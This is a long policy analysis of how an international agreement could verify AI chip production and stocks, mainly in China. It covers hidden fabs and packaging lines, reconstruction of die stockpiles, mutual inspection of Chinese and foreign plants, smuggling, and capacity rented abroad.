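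Some of these plants are next to plants with a different legal status. PXW, an advanced logic maker in the network, is on the Entity List, a US blacklist that restricts what suppliers may sell to listed companies. Across the street, Pengjin was building a cleanroom for gallium nitride chips and could import nearly all the machines an advanced logic line needs. Pensun, another firm in the network, was building next to SMIC. The United States added it to the list in December 2024.

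The two SMIC buildings that share an overhead wafer track are split in the same way. The unlisted one is allowed to import machines because it officially makes only older kinds of chip. Patel and colleagues infer that such neighbours share equipment, but they don't document a particular machine or wafer moving between buildings. A verifier should still treat connected buildings as one site, because a declared fab could otherwise send half-finished wafers next door for steps that inspectors never see.

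Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Huawei was adding two dedicated fabs whose ownership was unclear. They could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. An agreement that listed fabs by company could easily miss them, so it should list fabs by location.

Huali's 7nm line shows how a new source of advanced chips can appear without a new building. According to the company's website, its Fab 6 in Shanghai makes 22nm and 28nm chips. Reuters' *China readies 7nm chip production in efforts to boost tech self-sufficiency*, published in March 2026, cited four people who said Huali was preparing a previously unreported 7nm process. Development at Fab 6 had begun in 2025 with help from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. The chip designer Biren was using the line for prototypes, and Huali planned capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

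The US government then ordered chip equipment companies to halt some shipments to the plant. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* reports that the order covered Fab 6 and a second site, Fab 8a, which doesn't appear on Huali's website. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, cites sources who believe Fab 8a is under construction and say Huawei plans to move some AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

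Chen (2026) later reported in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* that Hua Hong Grace has issued the shares for its purchase of 97.5 percent of Huali. That settles who owns Huali, but not how many 7nm wafers it makes. Reports of its planned 7nm capacity still rely on unnamed sources. Hua Hong Grace's accounts might eventually provide a check, because 3,000 advanced wafers a month would bring in $90 million a quarter at the illustrative price of $10,000 per wafer used earlier.

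### Telling an advanced fab from an ordinary one

China is building many ordinary fabs, and most signs of a fab are common to all fabs. ChinaTechNews' *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026) describes one plant, due by December 2027, that will process about 55,000 wafers a month for specialty chips. By the earlier estimate, 3,500 wafers a month, equal to about 6 percent of the Wuxi plant's capacity, could supply the logic for all of Huawei's Ascend 950s in 2026.

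| Sign | What it can show | Does it separate advanced logic from other chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom size | Rough maximum capacity | No |
| Ultrapure water | Whether the plant is running, and roughly how much | No |
| Power | Whether the plant is running | No |
| Gases and chemicals | Which production steps the plant uses | Partly, but memory plants use many of the same ones |
| Hiring | Which skills the plant needs | Sometimes |
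| Tool deliveries | Which kinds of chip the plant could make | Partly |
| Photomasks and prototypes | Which process a design uses | Yes, if a supplier or customer reveals them |

Water use may not reveal an advanced line hidden inside a large plant. Suppose an ordinary wafer takes 8 cubic metres of water and a 7nm-class wafer takes 16 (round numbers for illustration). The 3,500 advanced wafers would use 56,000 cubic metres a month, compared with 440,000 for the Wuxi plant. Adding the advanced line to a plant of that size would raise its water use by about 13 percent, which an outsider could easily mistake for a busy month or poor recycling.

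An observer can learn more from hiring. Transistors at 14nm and below usually have a raised fin of silicon, while those at 28nm are flat, so a supposed 28nm plant that recruits engineers with fin experience is worth visiting. But a state could transfer engineers from SMIC without advertising any jobs.

Checking for immersion scanners is most useful for ruling plants out. A fab without EUV needs them to make 7nm-class chips in volume, so inspectors could ignore any plant that had none. They would still have to visit many 28nm and DRAM plants, which also use immersion scanners. This method works only if inspectors know where all the scanners are. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) cites reports that a Chinese immersion scanner has entered mass production. If those reports are correct, inspectors would need delivery records from Chinese toolmakers as well as from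 ASML.

### Hidden stacking and packaging lines

HBM stacking and packaging lines are much easier to hide than a logic fab. They don't need immersion scanners, they tolerate more dust, and they can occupy part of a plant that packages ordinary chips.

A very small packaging line could be enough. By the earlier calculation, a state could need as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 20,000 Ascend 950s, to break a limit on training runs. If they were 950DTs and one package in five failed, the state would have to start 25,000 packages, using 50,000 logic dies and 100,000 HBM stacks. A bonding machine that places one die every ten seconds could build the stacks in less than six months. A similar machine could then place the 150,000 logic dies and stacks into packages in about 17 days of continuous work.

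The line would also need test equipment, package substrates and roughly 900 wafers of silicon interposers. Large interposers are the best lead, because few other products need them. Inspectors could ask interposer makers for customer lists and look for deliveries to plants that aren't on the register.

Hidden stacking and packaging lines can't produce accelerators on their own, because they need DRAM wafers and logic dies from fabs, which are harder to hide. If inspectors account for every wafer and die at the declared fabs, a hidden line can get its supply only from hidden fabs, smugglers or stocks the state built up before inspections began.

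### Why stocks are harder to find than plants

A stock of dies is easier to hide than a working fab because it needs only dry, locked storage, while a fab needs power, deliveries and hundreds of employees every day. Once cut from their wafers, the 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC would weigh about 3.5 tonnes and take up about 1.5 cubic metres. The silicon in China's 13 million foreign HBM stacks would take up about 1.1 cubic metres. Protective trays would add several times that volume, but either stock would still fit in an ordinary warehouse.

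People are also less likely to report a hidden stock than a secret fab. Building a secret fab after signing an agreement would require many people to take part in a violation. Storing dies before the agreement would break no rule, and only a few people would later need to know that the state had left the dies out of its declaration.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues may not cover stocks of memory. It gives countries 120 days to declare their clusters of AI chips, and defines AI chips as specialised integrated circuits designed primarily for AI. A loose Ascend die arguably meets that definition, but an HBM stack doesn't, so a state could leave stored HBM undeclared unless an annex covered it. The draft is stricter about broken chips, which countries must treat as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Countries also may not salvage parts without permission, which would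 prevent them from recycling HBM from old accelerators, at least for declared chips.

### Rebuilding past production

Since searching warehouses is unlikely to work, inspectors would have to calculate how large a hidden stock could be. For logic dies, the calculation is:

undeclared dies = good dies made + dies bought − dies used in packaging − dies destroyed − dies declared

Test records show how many good dies SMIC made, and TSMC's shipping records, which are outside China's control, show how many Huawei bought. Packaging records show how many of these dies went into accelerators or failed packages. Subtracting the packaged dies from the total made and bought gives the number that should be left in stock. Huawei's sales records can be used to check the number of finished chips. The same calculation works for HBM, using CXMT's test records and Samsung's sales.

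This method requires very accurate records. Suppose Huawei had obtained 6 million good dies and used 4.5 million, and inspectors knew each number to within 5 percent. They would estimate the remaining stock at 1.5 million, plus or minus about 375,000, and that error alone is enough dies for almost 190,000 two-die accelerators. To reliably detect 40,000 missing dies, enough for the logic in 20,000 Ascend 950s, inspectors would need to reduce the error to about 12,000, or 0.2 percent of all the dies obtained. Company totals are unlikely to be that accurate, so inspectors would have to trace individual wafers and dies from one set of records to the next.

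South Africa shows that such a reconstruction can succeed. After joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, it gave the IAEA years of operating records from its enrichment plant. Inspectors used them to recalculate past production and found no evidence that the country's declaration was incomplete. But South Africa had already given up its weapons and wanted to convince the inspectors of that.

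Scher and colleagues propose a similar reconstruction for finished accelerators. Designers (including Huawei), distributors and server makers would hand over sales records for the previous few years. Inspectors would check samples of them, interview technicians and encourage whistleblowers. In their draft, Scher and colleagues rate supply chain tracking as very useful for international verification of clusters of every size they cover, down to 16 H100-equivalents. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Official sales records would place these chips in the wrong country or not show where they went. The upper figure is larger than Huawei's 2026 output, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100-equivalents.

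Serial numbers offer a check that doesn't rely on sales records. Allied statisticians used them in the Second World War to estimate German tank production. If a factory numbers its products from 1 upwards, and m is the highest number in a random sample of k, the estimated total is

N ≈ m × (1 + 1/k) − 1

The error is roughly the total divided by the sample size, so a sample of 200 gives an error of about 0.5 percent. For August 1942, the method gave an estimate of 327 German tanks produced. German records later showed 342, while conventional intelligence had estimated 1,550.

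Inspectors could estimate how many Ascend chips Huawei has made from the serial numbers of those in declared data centres, provided Huawei numbered them in order. The estimate would include hidden chips only if they belonged to the same series, which is likely for chips made before anyone planned to hide them. If each die also carries its wafer's batch number, inspectors could list the batches that SMIC finished but that appear in no declared accelerator. Huawei would then have to show that the dies from those batches had failed or were in a declared store.

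### How large a hidden plant would matter

Scher and Thiergart write that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it. They also suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication. This judgement matters because they think a state that already had the chips could hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips. They describe most of their feasibility ratings as quick, low-confidence estimates.

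Scher and colleagues are similarly confident, but they concede in their draft that China has an emerging AI chip supply chain of its own. This matters because China already has the engineers, machines and suppliers, so it would need to hide only a small part of an industry that exists openly. An entire supply chain built from nothing would be harder to hide.

The table shows how small that part could be. It assumes the middle defect density of 0.26 per square centimetre and ignores packaging losses.

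| Secret output per year, in H100-equivalents | Ascend 950s | Wafers per month | Share of a 3,000-wafer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 67 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 670 | 22% |
| 450,000 | 900,000 | 3,000 | 100% |

If Huali's line reached 3,000 wafers a month and made only Ascend 950s, it could supply the logic for 900,000 a year, not far below Epoch's estimate of 1.07 million for 2026. A new line would probably have worse yields, but even at a tenth of the assumed yield, it would provide 45,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the smallest amount in the table.

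A line of 67 wafers a month would look like a research line. It would still need at least one of nearly every kind of machine, which would be expensive for so few wafers, but a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion could afford it. Equipment purchases might not reveal a larger line either. If the machines for 1,000 wafers a month cost $250 million, a round number for illustration, they would be about 3 percent of what Patel and colleagues think Huawei's network spent on foreign machines in 2024.

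This leaves people as the most promising source. If each of n employees has an independent chance p of reporting the plant in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 500 employees and a p of 0.5 percent, that chance is 92 percent. If fear or loyalty lowers p to 0.05 percent, the chance falls to 22 percent. Huali's line became public within about 15 months of the start of development, which is encouraging, but Huali was keeping a commercial secret and had an outside customer. Workers at a plant that violated a treaty would risk much more by speaking, and the plant would have no outside customers.

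A tip is useful only if inspectors can follow it up. The draft treaty would monitor plants that are "potentially producing" AI chips, which could include every fab with immersion scanners, whatever it claims to make. It also provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites, but the Executive Council has to approve them. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and its proactive decisions require consensus. If approving an inspection counts as such a decision, China could veto an inspection of its own hidden fab. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's own council votes to stop it.

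## Mutual inspection of Chinese and foreign chip plants

China is unlikely to open SMIC and CXMT to foreign inspectors without getting something comparable in return. It would most likely ask for counts at the plants that supply Nvidia and other US chip designers. TSMC makes most of their logic dies and packages most of their accelerators, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. The concentration that makes production monitoring feasible, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), would also help China, which could check nearly all of the US supply by watching four companies.

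Public data would not let China estimate foreign chip production accurately enough. Errors of 8 to 15 percent, like those in Epoch AI's past estimates of Nvidia's sales, would amount to 1.8 million to 3.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or two to four times what Huawei makes in a year.

### Equal percentages or equal quantities

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei will ship 880,000. The table shows what the same standard of accuracy would mean for each company.

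| Permitted error | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent each | 230,000 H100-equivalents | 8,800 H100-equivalents |
| 5 percent each | 1.15 million | 44,000 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents each | 0.43% of output | 11% of output |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents each | 0.04% | 1.1% |

A 1 percent error in counting Nvidia's output equals about a quarter of Huawei's output. Suppose each country accepted a cap at its 2026 level, and inspectors could count both sides' output with a standard error of 1 percent. Under the earlier rule for production caps, they could reliably detect a violation only once output was 3.4 percent over the cap. Nvidia's suppliers could exceed their cap by about 770,000 H100-equivalents before inspectors could reliably detect it, and Huawei's by only 30,000.

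Equal percentages make sense if the two governments care mainly about the balance between them. Nvidia's output is about 26 times Huawei's. If China hid 230,000 H100-equivalents, the true ratio would fall to about 21, but it would barely change if the US hid the same amount. US negotiators could therefore argue that China's count needs to be more precise in absolute terms.

If the agreement bans training runs above a certain size, equal quantities are the better standard, because a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents can do the same work in either country. The IAEA's significant quantity likewise doesn't change with the size of a state's nuclear industry.

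If inspections had to detect the same amount of diverted compute on both sides, the foreign plants would bear the heavier burden. Nvidia's chips average 3.9 H100-equivalents each, so 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 26,000 chips out of 5.9 million. If each chip has two large dies and TSMC scraps one die for every good one (a round number for illustration), inspectors would have to retest about 700 scrapped dies a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding a diversion of that size, compared with about 30 for Huawei's Ascend 950 dies. Retesting 700 dies is affordable, but honest test errors could easily outnumber the diverted dies.

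### Plants in six territories

Most of the foreign plants are in countries that would not be parties to a bilateral deal between Washington and Beijing.

| Territory | Main plants | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's leading logic fabs and most of its advanced packaging; Micron DRAM | Beijing and Taipei dispute who can give consent |
| South Korea | Most Samsung and SK Hynix DRAM and HBM | The law protects chip processes as national core technology |
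| Japan | Micron DRAM in Hiroshima | Japan and an American company must both agree |
| Singapore | Micron flash memory and a new HBM packaging plant | Singapore would need its own access agreement |
| United States | TSMC logic in Arizona; Micron DRAM | Export law restricts what foreign nationals may see |
| China | SK Hynix DRAM in Wuxi; Samsung flash memory in Xi'an | Korean trade secrets and US-controlled tools on Chinese soil |

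The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for bringing in the host countries. It banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Many of the American missiles were in Western Europe, so the United States signed a separate agreement with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain that let Soviet inspectors visit bases on their territory. South Korea, Japan and Singapore could sign similar agreements.

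They may not cooperate. All three have joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. But The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* points out that the group's declaration is non-binding, and that Singapore wants to work with both American and Chinese AI systems. South Korea has been especially protective of its plants. In 2018 its industry ministry found that even workplace safety reports from Samsung's chip factories contained national core technology.

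Taiwan is the hardest case because Beijing claims the island as part of China and objects to agreements that treat it as a state. Taipei, in turn, could hardly let Beijing consent on its behalf or admit inspectors who answered to a government that threatens to take the island by force. The IAEA faced a similar problem when Taiwan lost its place in the agency after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971, but it still inspects the island's nuclear material under an agreement with Taipei and Washington. A chip inspectorate could copy that arrangement or sign a contract directly with TSMC, and use staff from countries that both sides accept.

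The agreement would need to settle these terms before anything else took effect. *How to Catch a GPU* includes a rule that would halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. If that rule applied while TSMC's status was undecided, Beijing could stop most of the world's supply of AI chips by rejecting every proposal for inspecting the company.

The Korean-owned fabs in China also raise the question of which country their output should count toward. SK Hynix, one of Nvidia's main memory suppliers, makes a large share of its DRAM at its plant in Wuxi. Chinese law applies inside the plant, so China would have to declare it, but counting its wafers as Chinese compute would be misleading if the company ships the memory abroad. Inspectors could assign each plant to the country where it is located, but count its wafers toward the country that receives the memory.

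Inspections of American plants would also face legal obstacles. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in Arizona counts as exporting it to China. The 1998 law Congress passed to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If China wrote the same exception into its own law, it could refuse inspections of SMIC's plants whenever it liked.

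### Watching the gates

The INF Treaty also shows how inspectors can monitor a factory without going inside. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with an outwardly similar stage. Under the treaty, the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant's gates around the clock. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

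At Votkinsk, inspectors could measure, weigh and look inside any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Up to eight times a year, they could have a missile's launch canister opened. From 1990 they also had an X-ray machine that showed enough of the missile inside its canister to identify the type. They could patrol the perimeter but had no right to enter the assembly halls. The arrangement lasted until 2001.

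The exchange gave both sides equal rights but unequal information, because Votkinsk was still making missiles while Magna no longer made the banned missile's motors. China and the United States might likewise start by opening one plant each to inspection, even if one was much busier.

Gate monitoring worked for missiles because they are too big to fit in a car. But an employee could carry a wafer out of a fab in a rucksack, so inspectors would have to watch the exits from the cleanroom as well as the street gate. Finished wafers usually travel in boxes of 25, so a line that makes 20,000 a month ships about 800 full boxes, or 27 a day. Inspectors could easily open every box, read the wafers' identity marks and photograph the grid of dies.

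Inspectors at a fab's gate would learn its monthly output and, from die sizes and delivery addresses, its customers. By matching the identity marks on wafers entering and leaving, they would also learn how long each wafer takes to make. They would not see the machines' settings, or the yield if the dies were tested elsewhere.

A packaging plant is a better place for a gate. Accelerators leave it as finished products, and the numbers are manageable. Huawei's estimated 1.5 million a year is about 4,100 a day, and Nvidia's 5.9 million is about 16,000. But the gate would reveal more about yield. If parts for 100,000 packages go in and 80,000 accelerators come out, the packaging yield is about 80 percent. Counting only the finished chips would keep that figure secret, but the plant could then send out good chips as rejects. Inspectors could catch this by retesting the rejects, but that would also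 reveal the yield.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets inspectors inside but lets the host control what they see. A state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection. After the inspectors arrive in the country, the host has 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site and 108 hours, also counted from their arrival, to let them in. They then have up to 84 hours to inspect.

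Before the team enters, staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, so that inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. They may also let inspectors choose a set number of rooms at random instead of opening every room. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

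In a fab, staff could cover the screens that show machine settings and replace customers' names with codes. Inspectors could pick a box of wafers at random and view the dies through a camera that showed their size but blurred the circuits. If they needed to know whether a die was an accelerator, an instrument approved by both sides could check for large blocks of matrix-multiplication circuits and display only yes or no. In a packaging plant, staff could cover the bonding heads while inspectors counted finished chips and picked rejected chips for testing.

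| Method | Yield | Customers | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at a fab | Wafers lost on the line only | Visible from die sizes and addresses | Production time |
| Gate at a packaging plant | Visible if inspectors count parts and products | Visible | Dies and memory stacks per package |
| Managed access to a fab | Visible if inspectors check test results | Codes can hide names, but die size gives clues | Number and type of large machines |
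| Managed access to a packaging plant | Visible if inspectors retest rejects | Codes can hide names, but package layout gives clues | Machine count and likely bottlenecks |

The convention's timetable would have to change for chips, because staff could easily move photomasks and loose dies within 108 hours. Inspectors would still find a hidden production line, since a fab can't remove a scanner in that time without leaving obvious traces. The convention also exempts people and private cars leaving the site from inspection. That is sensible for drums of chemicals, but it is a serious gap for chips because dies fit in a pocket. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, so managed access has been practised in exercises but never used on a state suspected of cheating.

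### What each side would give away

SMIC is behind TSMC, so Chinese inspectors at TSMC might learn how to improve SMIC's processes. American inspectors would find little worth copying at SMIC, but they could learn which foreign machines it relies on and where its production is weakest, and Washington could use that to target its next export controls. SMIC might also have to show inspectors illegally supplied machines. China would probably demand a rule against using inspection findings to enforce export controls, and Congress would probably resist it.

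Memory makers have reason to worry about leaks, because South Korean prosecutors recently charged former Samsung employees with passing DRAM technology to CXMT. Even a count of finished packages could be commercially sensitive, because anyone who knew TSMC's count could predict Nvidia's sales before its investors did. Delaying publication by a quarter would reduce this problem, although inspectors would still have the figures early.

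Foundries also know a lot about their customers' products. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes this knowledge as useful for monitoring chip designs, and adds that independent teardowns can reveal some of the same information. Showing an inspector the layout of a chip already on sale therefore reveals little that a rival couldn't learn by buying the chip and taking it apart. Chips still in development need much stronger protection.

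In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) thinks such worries can feed on each other. A government that fears spying restricts access, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. He recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which most needed inspection.

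Daley's argument is about monitoring AI training, but it applies at least as strongly to fabs. He draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, whereas the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A fab that makes phone chips and accelerators on one line is more like the fermenter. A packaging line for HBM accelerators is easier to recognise and less involved in making other products, which is another reason to do the main count there.

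The case for inspections rests largely on what states have accepted before. Baker notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that many AI agreements could be verified without speculative technology, but they call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of them. Both works are mainly about AI chips in use, and neither shows that Samsung or TSMC would accept Chinese inspectors. The nuclear precedents also involved less commercial risk, because disclosing a site's location does not reveal the technology inside.

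Several proposals would reduce what inspectors learn. Daley wants systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected side check what left the building. Scher and colleagues suggest more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive data centres. At a packaging plant, a jointly built counter could scan every finished chip and release only the monthly total in H100-equivalents. That would hide product names and customers, but each side would first have to be confident that the other had not tampered with it. Ilhan and colleagues also recommend ways for chipmakers to share data without exposing trade secrets. Rival governments have not tried any of these proposals at a working fab.

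### What the US–China dialogue has covered

Washington and Beijing are discussing AI, but published accounts of the talks don't mention counting chips or inspecting plants. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

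Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these were or how they would apply. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

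The United States and China have discussed chips mainly as a trade dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent saying that China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to develop its own chips. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would make it hard for him to accept an international inspectorate at American fabs.

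Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the dialogue to produce a way of reporting incidents, not comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. McGuire said September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, so an incident channel could be a first step, but it would not give either side the right to enter chip plants.

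## What a production count says about compute in use

Even a perfect count of the accelerators made in China would leave out those that Chinese organisations import, smuggle or rent abroad. It also wouldn't show what any of the chips are doing. The compute that China can use at a given time is:

usable compute = existing stock + domestic production + legal imports + smuggled chips − exports − failed chips + capacity rented abroad

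Factory monitoring measures domestic production. The other terms need evidence from customs, courts, cloud companies and data centres.

### China's compute by source

The supply-side estimate of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk published in 2026 has four parts.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
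| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | 100% |

Huawei's Ascend chips make up about 700,000 of the first row, which includes chips with foreign dies and memory. The total doesn't subtract failed chips. If, for illustration, 5 percent of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China had failed, the total would be about 90,000 lower. Exports are probably small.

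Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's total would be 14 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by then. Most of the difference arises because Epoch leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers. ChinaTalk's figures for Huawei and legal imports alone come to about 6 percent.

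### Smuggled accelerators

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the alleged diversions in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for about 90 percent of this total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

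Epoch thinks the true amount is almost certainly higher than 300,000, because much smuggling goes undetected. It could also be lower, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch assumes that journalists and prosecutors have found between 10 and 80 percent of diverted compute. If 140,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total would be 175,000 if they found 80 percent and 1.4 million if they found 10 percent.

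Epoch also estimates smuggling from the Chinese side, by multiplying the number of dealers by the volume each one sells. Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One new case can change such estimates substantially, as when the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Compute depends on the type of chip as well as the number. Epoch's count of chips smuggled in 2025 is 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their compute is 54 percent higher because it assumes that a larger share were Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation.

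Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone being caught. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the value per unit in the Supermicro case. Differences in how the two countries record goods in transit could explain some of the gap.

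### What happened to the H200

In one forecast for 2026, legally imported Nvidia H200s would supply about 60 percent of China's new compute, Ascends made in China about 25 percent, and smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad the rest. The total was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. If one B300, a Blackwell chip, equals 2.5 H100s, the total is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, including 480,000 H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100.

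Most of the H200s seem not to have reached mainland China. The United States eased its licensing policy in January 2026, but Beijing held back its own approval. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. It also cites a July report that Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost about three times as much on the mainland as a year earlier, which also suggests that few of the chips were getting in.

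On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of them and related products in the quarter ending 25 October. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 H200s, while the 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may have recorded most of those sales in other quarters or under other customers, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

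If the number is right, the Hong Kong stock equals about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. Beijing could add it to the mainland's compute without any factory making another chip.

The forecast also seems too low for Huawei. A quarter of the total would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 in 2026. The table corrects the forecast step by step, assuming roughly 100,000 H200s arrived.

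| Case | H200s | Ascends | Smuggled and other | Ascend share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 480,000 | 200,000 | 120,000 | 25% |
| Few H200s arrive | 100,000 | 200,000 | 120,000 | 48% |
| Huawei also meets Epoch's estimate | 100,000 | 880,000 | 120,000 | 80% |
| Smuggling also stays at Epoch's 2025 level | 100,000 | 880,000 | 480,000 | 60% |
| Beijing also releases the Hong Kong stock | 700,000 | 880,000 | 480,000 | 43% |

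Domestic Ascend chips therefore probably made up well over a quarter of China's new compute in 2026, but the share depends heavily on smuggling and Chinese government decisions.

Legal imports may soon include large numbers of less powerful chips, which a balance that counted only data-centre accelerators would miss. The Indian Express's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, mainly to run trained models. US rules allow Nvidia to sell these workstation cards in China. One source said that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders, or about 150,000 to 300,000 cards.

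### Capacity rented abroad

Chinese companies can use chips in other countries without owning them. ChinaTalk estimates this overseas compute by adding up known and reported clusters, the largest of which ByteDance and Oracle are developing in Johor, Malaysia, and then allowing for undiscovered ones. Its median estimate would add 56 percent to the compute inside China, though ChinaTalk calls the figure "the mother of all uncertainties". King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, similarly argues that renting even a modest share of US cloud compute could add over 60 percent.

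An analyst has to avoid counting the same chip as both smuggled and rented. If Megaspeed's missing chips are still in Malaysia and Chinese customers use them remotely, the chips count as rented capacity.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel over long distances. A reader objected that this delay shouldn't prevent training and that Chinese limits on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle. The objection is persuasive when a whole run fits in one data centre, since most of the traffic then stays inside the building.

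A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could reduce rented capacity and make it easier to measure. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre giving Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each number. An H100 is rated at 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

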